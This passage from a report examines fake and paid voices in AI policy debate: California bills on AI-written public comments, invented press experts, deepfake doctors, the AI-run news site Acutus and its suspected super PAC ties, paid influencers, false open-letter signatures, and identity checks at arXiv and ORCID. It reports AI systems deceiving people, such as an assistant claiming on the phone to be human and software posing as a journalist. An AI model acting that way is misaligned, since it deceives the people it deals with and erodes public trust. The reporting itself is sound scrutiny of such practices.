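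| Real expert who signs AI-written text | Allowed in ordinary quantities | Not covered |
| Real expert who hides a payment | Not covered | Perhaps covered, if it creates a false impression of public support |

SB 1159 would do little about a campaign that put forged signatures on a human-written template, so a company accused under it would have good reason to deny using AI. AB 1736 applies whether or not AI was used, but its ban on false names covers messages to state officials and may not protect a regional air board.

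Enforcement will also be difficult. SB 1159 lets agencies check for AI with tools that another California law requires AI developers to provide. Most comments are text, but as the committee describes that law, the tools have to recognise audio, images and video.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because officials would have to question people to find out whether they had used AI. California's open-meetings law lets people speak to local bodies without giving their real names. An employee of an AI company who wanted to warn a city council about a product might depend on that protection, and might stay silent if asked to prove their identity.

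### Submissions on AI policy

None of these cases concerned AI policy, but governments consult the public about AI too. In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a national strategy, and published the more than 10,000 submissions it received. Anyone can run an AI-text detector over such a collection, as Pangram did with the ICLR reviews, but the results would likewise not show whether a flagged submission came from a citizen who used a chatbot to tidy their own letter or from an operator who used one to write a thousand letters.

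If hundreds of submissions to a consultation made the same unusual points in the same order, they would probably share a source, which might be a campaign's template, a popular chatbot or one person using many names. Submission times and sender addresses would help distinguish these possibilities, but a published collection may omit them, in which case only the agency can check.

Showing that a submission influenced policy would be harder. A recommendation in the final plan might match a submission because officials read it, because they had already agreed with it, or because a lobbyist had made the same point in a meeting. An auditor could instead start from the finished policy, list the technical claims it relies on, and trace each one to whoever supplied it. There would be far fewer claims than submissions, so people could check by hand whether each supplier exists and has evidence for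 the claim.

Software may soon process public comments before officials read them. California is already using AI to gather the public's views on how the technology affects jobs, according to Planning Magazine. If the software counts similar submissions as separate opinions, a single operator could make a fringe worry about AI look widespread.

### Experts who supply quotes

Invented experts are much better documented in the press than in consultations. Waugh's investigation of "Rebecca Leigh", the supposed biochemist who commented on avocados and budgeting, was part of a series in Press Gazette. The publication later listed 50 experts whose identity or qualifications it doubted, and who together had appeared in the press more than 1,000 times.

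The main motive is commercial. A news website that quotes an expert often links to the company the expert represents, and search engines treat links from respected sites as a sign of quality. The company then appears higher in search results, even if no reader believed the quote. This is why the same "expert" will comment on almost any subject.

Press Gazette's list of 50 doubtful experts cannot be used to estimate what share of quoted experts are fake, because its reporters looked for suspicious people and nobody has counted how many experts the same publications quoted in total. Some of the 50 may also be real people with exaggerated qualifications.

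A reporter who searches for an unfamiliar expert and finds 20 earlier articles quoting them will probably feel reassured. But if the reporters who wrote those articles each relied on the earlier coverage, no one after the first reporter checked the expert, and the first may not have either.

A reporter can check whether a commentator is real by asking for a live conversation, looking for the person in a professional register, or contacting the person's institution through a number found independently. Registers work well for doctors and many psychologists, but nobody licenses specialists in AI safety. Conversation is also becoming a weaker test. Research Gold's AI assistant, for example, insisted on the phone that it was human. For someone who claims to test models at a university or an evaluation organisation, calling the institution is probably the best check.

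Someone trying to influence AI legislation would also be harder to spot than the people on Press Gazette's list. A company that wants links benefits from dozens of quotes on dozens of subjects, and that range gave "Leigh" away. A political operator needs the quotes to persuade, so they would do better to invent one or two experts who spoke rarely and only about AI.

### Borrowed names and faces

Editors can also be wrong about who is writing for them. The Acutus reporter "Michael Chen" was invented, but in September 2026 someone posing as a real writer, Caroline Williams, sold a story to *Science* (*Fake Caroline*, Columbia Journalism Review). An editor who searches for an impersonated writer's name finds that writer's real articles, and so has little reason to contact the writer separately.

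Deepfake videos can imitate an expert's face and voice as well as use their name. In 2025 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found hundreds of deepfake videos of doctors and other well-known people on social media, directing viewers to a food supplement seller. The company denied any connection with the videos. One of the people impersonated was David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who studies health inequalities and children's health. The makers had altered footage of a genuine conference talk so that Taylor-Robinson seemed to discuss menopause symptoms and recommend products with no proven benefit. TikTok took about six weeks to remove the videos after Taylor-Robinson complained.

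The best clue was the mismatch between the professor's field and the advice, which a viewer would notice only after reading about the research.

A fake video on AI safety need not contain that mistake. Many AI researchers have hours of talks and interviews online, which a forger could use to fake a video of a model-testing specialist declaring a particular model safe. Colleagues would probably alert a famous researcher within hours, but a less prominent one might not hear of the video until after a committee had seen it, and six weeks is longer than many consultations stay open.

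## Synthetic and paid voices in the dispute over AI safety

The best-documented synthetic voice in the dispute over AI safety is "Michael Chen," a fake reporter who asked Nathan Calvin of Encode to comment on a Tennessee bill. Calvin found the email odd because it gave the full title of an article that supposedly did not exist yet and offered only a written interview. He passed it to Tyler Johnston. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* identifies Johnston as executive director of the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. The Midas Project campaigns against OpenAI and publishes Model Republic, which ran Johnston's investigation of the news site Acutus in April 2026.

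Johnston therefore had a reason to look for a connection with OpenAI. But most of the evidence about how the site worked came from code and records that anyone could open in a web browser.

### How Acutus made its articles

Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects from cryptocurrency to Senate races. It named no editors or authors. About 15% of the articles covered AI. These tended to attack Anthropic and the states that regulate AI, and blamed journalists and grassroots campaigners for recent violence against OpenAI.

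Johnston ran every article through Pangram's detector, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written. The detector has a low error rate, so humans are very unlikely to have written most of the articles.

Based on the code, an operator probably filled in a form with background for the AI to use and questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask, then pressed a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Other tools appear to have extracted quotes from research notes and checked the draft's style, sources and accuracy. Johnston reconstructed the form without seeing anyone use it.

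The site's public database gives firmer evidence of how little work the operators did. It recorded when someone resolved each problem that the software had flagged. For a typical article, 44 seconds passed between the first resolution and the last, and Acutus published the article 10 seconds later. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles even though the software's overall rating was still that the text needed revision.

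Acutus called its work "expert-sourced journalism", but many of its quotes appear to be real people's words taken from existing web pages, not statements made to Acutus.

At least one expert answered a request. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share some thoughts with "a production of a number of independent journalists". The post linked to an article on hiring people for their skills, which Acutus had published eight days before a bill on that subject headed to the floor of the House. Johnston concludes that software interviewed Fuller, which is likely given the code and the email to Calvin, but Fuller's post doesn't describe the interview. Fuller's comment was apparently genuine, so it was not synthetic expert commentary. The deception concerned who was asking and whether the publication was independent.

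Other articles quoted unnamed Republican Senate staffers and strategists, whose remarks supported the side the article favoured. Johnston suspects that someone typed these quotes into the system. An LLM could also have made them up, which would make them the closest thing on Acutus to invented experts. Nobody can check where the quotes came from, because the articles give no names.

### Readers and targets

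Hardly anyone seems to have read the site. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Google searches for it returned almost nothing else. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), Acutus had almost no traffic and, as of August, had published nothing since the investigation.

The operators of Acutus may have hoped that AI systems would also read its articles. Acutus let any publisher reprint them for free, and its site included files that invited AI systems to read it and described it as independent journalism. A legislator's aide who asked a chatbot about an AI bill could in principle have received an argument from an Acutus article without visiting the site, though nobody has shown that this happened.

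One Acutus article may have directly harmed John Sherman, an AI safety advocate and former broadcast journalist. Sherman had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The article named the clients of his video production and consulting firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast, and said Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. It said that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him.

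If that client left because of the question, a synthetic reporter changed the client's decision. But Acutus is the only source for the client's remark, and the client may have left earlier for other reasons.

Fuller is the only expert Acutus is known to have misled, and only about who was publishing the quote. Calvin saw through the email. No researcher or official has reported changing their mind about an AI safety claim because of anything on the site.

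### Who was behind the site

Johnston suspected that the site served Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC that opposes much AI regulation. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main donors are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

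The first lead was Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, who had written or shared two of the four posts on X. Acutus also quoted him as an outside voice, and it wrote a surprising amount about politics in New Hampshire, where he is based. Its articles often favoured Novus's clients. For instance, PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, is a Novus client, and an Acutus article attacked the pharmacy middlemen whom PhRMA wanted Congress to rein in. The article's internal source log listed "PhRMA statements", although the published text quoted nobody from PhRMA.

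Another Novus client is Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Some links in this chain are public facts, and others are guesses.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Novus ran Acutus | Hynes's posts, the undisclosed quote, articles that favoured Novus's clients | Inferred, with good circumstantial support |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's own list of clients | Documented |
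| The head of Targeted Victory co-founded Leading the Future | Moffatt's public role | Documented |
| A vendor working for Leading the Future used Acutus | Leading the Future's reply to the investigation | Conceded, in cautious terms |
| Leading the Future knowingly paid for Acutus | The links above | Inferred, and denied |
| OpenAI paid for Acutus | Brockman's donations and OpenAI staff's ties to the super PAC | Inferred, and denied |

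Documented links cannot make up for inferred ones, because every link has to be true. Suppose a reader of the original investigation thought it 80% likely that Novus ran the site, 60% likely that, if so, it produced the AI articles for Targeted Victory, and 60% likely that, if both were true, Targeted Victory was acting for Leading the Future. The probability that all three were true would be about 29%. A public relations firm has many clients, and any of them, or none, might have wanted those articles.

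Leading the Future's reply was better evidence than the client lists. The newsletter Obsolete quotes it as saying, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article". The super PAC added that a third-party vendor had apparently used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. So someone Leading the Future was paying probably did use Acutus. But Leading the Future did not name the vendor in the quoted reply, and the vendor could have been using Acutus for a different client.

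Some later accounts dropped Johnston's caution. Johnston wrote in the headline that the super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, and introduced the conclusion with "If I'm right". Futurism's *Pressing Matter* likewise described the connections as "not a smoking gun". But Obsolete, whose author is a critic of OpenAI, later wrote that Johnston had "caught" Build American AI, a sister organisation of the super PAC, paying a contractor that used AI journalists. Plagiarism Today described massive companies and super PACs as backers of the site, but acknowledged that Leading the Future and OpenAI might be telling the truth. The claim about the South Coast emails had similarly been stated with more certainty as others repeated it.

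### Whether Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI

OpenAI says it has given no money or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, donates in a personal capacity. But Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped set up the super PAC, Leading the Future, though he denies any part in its daily decisions. In June 2026 Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI again denied it. Leamer should know who funds his organisation, but he may have used the company's name loosely to mean Brockman.

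Officials apparently do the same. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. This is only one person's account, but it is rare evidence of how officials judge the voices in this dispute, and it suggests that they attribute an organisation's views to its donors. Such an official would treat similar statements from the super PAC and OpenAI as a single opinion, which would be roughly right if the same executives shaped both.

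Equating OpenAI with the super PAC may also lead officials to misread the company's position. OpenAI employees insist that the two hold opposite views on some issues.

### Paying real people to speak

Build American AI has also tried to pay real people to speak. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering social media influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. An employee of SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Lorenz had also received an offer, so the scheme's existence is hard to dispute.

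An influencer who accepts the money without disclosing it hides an interest, just as a real expert does by hiding a payment, and this can happen without any software. At $5,000 each, $100,000 would buy videos from 20 influencers. A viewer who saw several of the videos might take them for independent judgements, even though one organisation had chosen the message for all 20.

An offer of payment does not show how many influencers accepted, or how many of those told their viewers they were paid. Plagiarism Today refers to undisclosed payments to influencers, and the organisers' stated aim of being subtle suggests that they did not want prominent labels. Each video still has to be checked for disclosure, because viewers can discount a video if the influencer says "this is a paid partnership".

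The evidence of payment is weaker in an earlier case. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, had published suspiciously similar posts opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similar wording suggests a common source, which could have been a paid script or talking points sent to people who already agreed. The headline raises the possibility of payment, but the similarities alone cannot establish it. The posts also don't seem to have deterred many legislators, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority later that month.

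Critics have accused OpenAI of a related tactic. Johnston mentions in one sentence of the Acutus investigation the accusation that the company "quietly astroturfed" a children's safety coalition to make its own policies more credible. The groups and parents in such a coalition can be real and sincere, but legislators may be misled about its independence. They may trust a children's group precisely because it seems to have no stake in the AI industry. OpenAI has also pointed to its children's safety proposals when distancing itself from the super PAC, so support from an apparently independent coalition would have been valuable to it.

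Whether this was astroturfing depends on what the company paid for, when the members learned of it and what the coalition told legislators. None of the accounts cited here identifies a legislator who changed position because of the coalition.

Build American AI claims nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, but Johnston says it built the list through extensive paid advertising. This is a milder concern, because the supporters are real people and advertising is normal for a campaign. Still, their number mostly reflects the advertising budget, so it is poor evidence of how many people would have cared about the issue unprompted.

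### Invented opponents

Two anonymous accounts on X are a different case because readers could not know who was behind them. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Obsolete reports that Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI.

The "John Doomer" account used violent language. Two weeks before an attack on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's property, it answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Other posts boasted of trying to sabotage data centres' cooling systems.

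If Build American AI ran or paid for this account, opponents of AI regulation were supplying the violent rhetoric that they blamed on their critics. A legislator who saw the posts might take real AI safety researchers less seriously. A fake extremist would do more damage than a fake supporter, who adds only one unreliable voice, because the extremist can discredit many reliable ones. The connection is uncertain, however, because Obsolete reports it without setting out the evidence. A link could also mean anything from full control of the account to one careless contractor.

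It is also unclear how much of this material an AI wrote. Johnston says that a separate anonymous account used AI-generated posts to make it look as though the public opposed OpenAI's critics, including Johnston. Johnston has also documented automated accounts, all called Melanie and posing as young women, that boosted posts from groups linked to Leading the Future. Anyone can pay to have someone else's posts boosted, so the boosts do not show who paid for them.

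No official or researcher has said that any of these accounts affected their view of AI risk. Any such effect would be hard to detect, because people seldom remember which posts gave them a poor impression of a movement.

### Money on the side of AI safety

Organisations that warn about AI pay for publicity too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, runs a Digital Media Accelerator that offers money to people who make videos and other online material about AI. Unlike a private offer through a marketing agency, the programme is publicly advertised and open to applications, so anyone can find out that the institute pays creators.

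For viewers, however, the difference may be small. They are equally uninformed whether a creator fails to mention a grant from the institute or $5,000 from Build American AI. A grant may leave a creator freer than a script does, but it still helps decide who can afford to make videos about AI. Both sides should be judged by whether viewers can see who paid and what the payment required.

Critics also charge that AI safety advocacy as a whole is astroturfed. They point to its dependence on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes how Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund much of this work through the foundation Good Ventures and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.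 Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has long argued against the movement's view of AI.

Concentrated funding is a reason to count these groups as fewer independent voices than their number suggests. The same reasoning applies to the evaluators that share funders and to the groups around Leading the Future.

But shared funding alone doesn't make a movement astroturf. Astroturfing requires invented supporters or a hidden sponsor, and Goertzel learned of much of this funding from disclosures by the funders or recipients. The donors also don't all have the same interests. Moskovitz, who helps fund many of the warnings about AI companies, was an early investor in Anthropic.

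The same questions apply to those who investigated Acutus. One reader commented under Johnston's article that Model Republic should say who writes it and who pays for it, since its "about" page named no author. The article carries Johnston's name, but a reader who arrived from a link might well not know that its publisher campaigns against the company Johnston accused.

### False names on open letters

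False endorsements were a problem in the AI safety debate as early as March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. This open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone could add a name through an online form. The early names listed included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun publicly denied signing and said he disagreed with the letter's premise.

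Signing the letter with a famous person's name took seconds and didn't require an LLM. This is the simplest form of impersonated endorsement because there is no text to write. The false names also made the genuine ones easier to mock. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell did support the letter, but news reports had to explain which famous signatories were real.

The institute stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up with checking, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list. This protected the signatures that mattered most to readers, but for the much longer list below, which eventually passed 30,000 names, readers had to trust the institute's general procedures.

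Later letters reduced the problem in different ways. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories gave each person's position and separated AI scientists from other notable figures. A shorter list of well-known people is easier to check, because anyone falsely listed is likely to hear about it and object. *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, published in June 2024, had 13 signatories, all current or former employees of AI companies. Six were anonymous, so readers had to rely on the seven who gave their names.

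In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, which supported Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The organisers checked that signatories worked at the companies but let them stay anonymous to the public. Anonymity suits people who fear for their jobs, but without names, readers have to trust the organisers, who could make mistakes or invent supporters.

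None of these methods measures how carefully a signatory thought about the text. A verified professor's signature counts the same whether they signed after ten seconds or after a week spent on the question.

Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded publicly to the 2023 letter in April of that year. They shared some of its concerns but found parts of it alarmist, and they called for an international summit on AI. They were already writing a law on the subject, so the letter may have affected their timing more than their opinions. Nothing suggests that the false signatures influenced their response, since the real ones were impressive enough and the press had quickly exposed the fakes.

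### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon added. According to Goertzel, more than 100 million people had seen the post within a day, though such figures normally count views rather than separate people.

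Nobody seriously doubts that Coxon exists or knows the subject. Even Goertzel, who is hostile to Coxon's views, calls Coxon "the real thing technically". Coxon won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, by Coxon's own account, spent three years at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Reports of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months.

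Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also backed the warning. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This reply is stronger evidence than the number of views, because it came from someone with inside knowledge who was admitting something awkward about Hubinger's own employer.

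The suspicion was that Coxon was not independent. Goertzel first took the story more or less at face value, then came to see it as part of an organised media campaign by effective altruists. The evidence is mainly about Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. Coxon also received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, according to the Capital Research Center. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip", because the records that named recipients no longer seem to be public.

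Goertzel also points out that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Coxon's career fitted that advice, but this does not show that anyone directed it. It seems unlikely that someone would spend three years helping OpenAI build more capable models just to prepare for one post on X.

Goertzel's criticism is still partly reasonable. People who feared AI before they joined a company are more likely to leave in alarm whatever they find there, so their resignations are weaker evidence about the company. Suppose a researcher with no earlier opinion would resign with a public warning 5% of the time if the company were reckless and 1% of the time if it were careful. The resignation would have a likelihood ratio of 5, and a reader who started at 50% should become 83% confident that the company was reckless.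 If a researcher who was already worried would resign 20% of the time at a reckless company and 10% at a careful one, the ratio would be only 2, and the reader should stop at 67%. Coxon's background should therefore weaken the evidence but not reverse it.

However, Coxon reportedly resigned two months before receiving any shares in Anthropic, which someone who did not believe the warning would have been reluctant to do. By Spence's reasoning, the resignation is therefore a good signal of sincerity. It is a poorer signal of accuracy, because people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

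Later in the month, unnamed sources made a more specific accusation in Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026). They said DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that no third-party organisation was involved. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a leading advocate of halting AI development, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

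If this is true, Coxon misled people about having help, and readers would be right to trust Coxon's other statements about the campaign less. It would not show that the warning was synthetic or that anyone paid for it. A person who suddenly receives hundreds of interview requests has an ordinary reason to accept help. The claim about Soares matters more because it implies that the firm knew of the resignation beforehand, but it comes from a single anonymous source.

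Obsolete rejects the idea of a manufactured sensation, arguing that no astroturf campaign could attract 100 million views in a day. This defence is weak because a public relations firm can time an announcement that millions of people then find interesting for their own reasons.

Goertzel is the only researcher in the case who reports a change of judgement. The change was in Goertzel's opinion of Coxon, since Goertzel already disagreed with the movement's view of AI. It was prompted by a search that Goertzel and a son made through Coxon's past, and involved no synthetic commentary. Pirate Wires makes a much larger claim, that Coxon largely caused a national debate that is deciding how the United States regulates AI, but it names no official whom Coxon persuaded.

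Dated emails between Coxon and DEY. would do more to settle the accusation than any further research into Coxon's friends and scholarships. If the first email came after the post, the firm was managing attention that already existed. If it came weeks earlier, Coxon's denial would be hard to defend, but critics would still have to address Hubinger's agreement with the warning.

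## Identity checks and provenance records for scholarly discussion

Everyone who questioned Jacob Coxon's warning knew who had written it. They argued about a scholarship, a fellowship and a public relations firm, and no identity check could have settled those arguments. Most schemes for verifying people or texts establish less than readers want to know, so it helps to separate the questions first.

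A reader of an expert's comment might want to know whether the sender controls the account it came from, whether each name belongs to a different human, who the sender legally is, whether they are qualified, whether they wrote the text, whether they are independent of interested parties, and whether the claim is true. In the table, "yes" means a scheme establishes the point when it works as designed, and "partly" means it provides some evidence.

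| Scheme | Account | Unique human | Legal identity | Qualifications | Authorship | Independence | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University email check | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| ORCID record filled in by its owner | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| ORCID entry supplied by an employer | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Match with past publications | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
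| Vouching by an established researcher | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| STM framework with every check in use | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Signed content record (C2PA) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Text watermark | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Disclosure of AI use and funding | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

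No single scheme covers all seven. Even together, the schemes provide no evidence of independence beyond the commenter's own word, and none of them tests the claim.

### Email addresses and ORCID records

Clicking the link in a verification email shows that a person can read the inbox it was sent to. If the address belongs to a university, the website also takes this as evidence that they have a connection to the university. The 94 false reviewers at OpenReview all passed this check, many by using aliases.

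Publishers describe a cruder kind of fraud. STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, asked 12 publishers how impostors got into their systems. They ranked made-up email addresses at free services such as Gmail as the most common method, and fake accounts created through a university's own administrators as the least common. STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024) therefore suggests that requiring a confirmed institutional identity would be a good defence.

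The publishers gave their best guesses, not counts, and the OpenReview cases make that conclusion look optimistic. Most journals accept any working email address, so an impostor has no reason to get a university one. If journals required university addresses, some impostors would presumably learn to make aliases too. Shah and colleagues want universities to flag aliases created in another person's name, let outsiders confirm who owns an address, and investigate reports of identity theft.

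ORCID, a nonprofit, gives each researcher a permanent number and a public record of their jobs and papers. Anyone can open a record and list a professorship on it. ORCID does not verify people's identities or prevent them from opening several records.

An entry in an ORCID record is better evidence when an organisation supplies it. A university can add a statement that a person works there, and the record shows that the university added it. ORCID calls such entries trust markers. If one turns out to be false, everyone can see who was responsible, and ORCID can delete it and expel an organisation that refuses to correct it.

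To protect their privacy, researchers can also display only the domain of a verified work email address. According to ORCID, about 2.9 million active records have a verified institutional domain. Domain verification is still an email check, so an impostor with an alias could probably pass it.

There is little evidence on how much fraud these markers prevent. SCImago (2026), a research group that ranks universities, instead studied whether institutions that supply entries perform better and rank higher. ORCID, which collaborated on the study, says it found no evidence that adopting ORCID directly improves an institution's ranking.

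### Past publications

An impostor can copy a professor's list of papers but usually can't log in to the account that submitted them. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend that conferences link each reviewer to their earlier work. If the papers were submitted through the same platform, it can require the reviewer to use the same account or email address. If they appeared elsewhere, the reviewer can log in through ORCID, and the platform can compare their ORCID iD with the one attached to the papers. Computing conferences would have to use ORCID more widely for the second check to work.

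This check would stop most people who merely use someone else's name, but not those who steal a password or who have bought authorship of several papers from a paper mill and can truthfully claim to have published them.

They also propose ways to detect manipulation. Platforms could examine profiles created just before a deadline, look for accounts that share a network address or browser settings, and merge duplicate profiles. Public profiles let real researchers notice when someone else is using their name. Conferences often reuse the previous year's reviewer list, so an undetected impostor can be invited back each year.

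Some conferences already add randomness when they assign papers, so even a perfectly matched reviewer may not get the paper they want. If a conference limits the chance of any particular match to 50%, an impostor with one false profile is assigned their own paper to review at most half the time. With three profiles, the chance that at least one is assigned the paper is up to 87.5%, assuming the draws are independent. Randomness therefore works much better if the platform also finds duplicate profiles.

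OpenReview has adopted several of the recommendations, but Shah and colleagues give no figures for how much fraud they have prevented.

### Vouching and arXiv's other rules

People without publications could instead have an established researcher vouch for them. arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, used to let newcomers submit if they had an email address at a reputable institution. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026 they have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, because fraudulent submissions were rising.

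arXiv gives a newcomer a six-character code to send to a possible endorser, who must have posted enough papers in the field within the past five years. The endorser enters the code and chooses whether to endorse the newcomer. They should know the newcomer or look at the paper, but need not read it closely or judge whether it is correct. arXiv keeps the answer private and can stop people from endorsing others.

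An endorsement is therefore weak evidence of qualifications and no evidence of a paper's quality. Its value also depends on what endorsers stand to lose. Shah and colleagues want consequences to spread through the network, so that vouching for a cheat harms the endorser too. A harsh penalty would make endorsers careful, but it would also give them a reason to refuse to endorse anyone they don't know.

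Established authors face different rules. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. 404 Media quotes examples such as invented references and a leftover note from the LLM to fill in real numbers. Software looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the penalty to CERN Courier (2026). After the year is up, an author can ask to return, and in some cases must first submit work that has passed peer review. After three such papers, arXiv typically lifts the restriction. It holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. Without that condition, anyone could get a rival banned by adding their name to a careless paper.

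Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that it could be enforced at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson gave no count of suspensions, so outsiders cannot judge how well the ban works. It also catches only careless authors, since someone who looks up every reference and deletes the chatbot's remarks can still post a paper whose argument they never read. Sigurðsson expects any detection tool to be useful only for a short time, because AI systems improve and users adapt.

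On 1 October arXiv also began limiting each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the limit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

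Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but only 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. A server whose submissions double every two years grows by about 3% in an average month, so the limit may have had some effect, but one month of data is not enough to tell.

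The limit applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns, as telescoper (2026) points out. The limit establishes none of the seven properties in the table, but it makes mass production harder. An operator posting 100 papers in a month now needs 50 accounts, and each new account needs an endorsement.

An earlier arXiv rule shows how a filter can miss most of the papers it is meant to catch. In late 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review papers that had not already passed peer review, because so many were AI-generated. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, confirms that LLM-generated text was more common in review papers. But other kinds of papers are far more numerous and included almost six times as many LLM-generated ones, so blocking every LLM-generated review would remove only about one in seven LLM-generated papers. The rule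 could also remove half the papers in Computers and Society, the category where researchers post much of their work on AI policy.

### The publishers' framework

STM's Researcher Identity Verification Framework is a method for choosing among these checks. A journal first assesses how much damage a person in a given role could do. It then offers several ways to prove identity, weighs the evidence, and decides whether to let the person continue or ask for more. Finally, it reports what it learns, so that a university can discipline someone who cheated or another journal can recognise someone the first journal has already verified.

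Identity checks provide different kinds of evidence. In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, a presentation of the framework, Northover lists three things to look for: individual identity, evidence of academic work, and a route to consequences if the person breaks the rules. A Gmail address provides none of these, while a passport check establishes identity and accountability but gives no evidence of academic work.

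With federated login, the journal sends the user to their university's own sign-in page, and the university reports back that they have signed in. It may add whether they are staff, a student or a former student, and it can keep a log in case of trouble. However, some universities give accounts to people who do no research, and universities in many countries lack the necessary systems.

The 2024 report argues that a journal should prefer a verified person with no research record to an impressive record it can't link to a person, because it can at least hold the verified person accountable. This makes sense for journals, which can ban people. It helps less with a one-off comment on an AI rule, because the commenter may not care about being banned from commenting again.

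ChronosHub's *Trust through verification* (2025) reports that Andrew Heard of the engineering society IEEE argued at a November 2025 webinar for stricter checks on guest editors than on authors. A corrupt guest editor can accept dozens of papers, so thoroughly checking one guest editor may prevent more harm than checking many authors.

Journals have been slow to act on this advice. Lloyd (2026), in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, writes that "relatively little has changed to date" and that most editorial systems still accept personal email addresses as proof of identity. Lloyd belongs to the STM group that wrote the framework and runs a company that sells identity services, so this admission of low uptake is credible. No one has measured the effect on fraud either. ChronosHub, which is building verification software and planned to run pilots, conceded in its webinar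 slides that the benefit to research integrity "is still a hypothesis".

Lloyd's best argument is that paper mills create identities in bulk at almost no cost, so even a small expense for each one could make the business unprofitable. But that expense would not deter someone who needs only one invented expert for a single hearing on an AI bill and could spend weeks preparing the identity.

Hylke Koers, an STM official, acknowledges in The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) that no framework can eliminate all fraud, but he expects STM's framework to make fraud harder to commit and easier to trace.

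### Proving that each commenter is a different human

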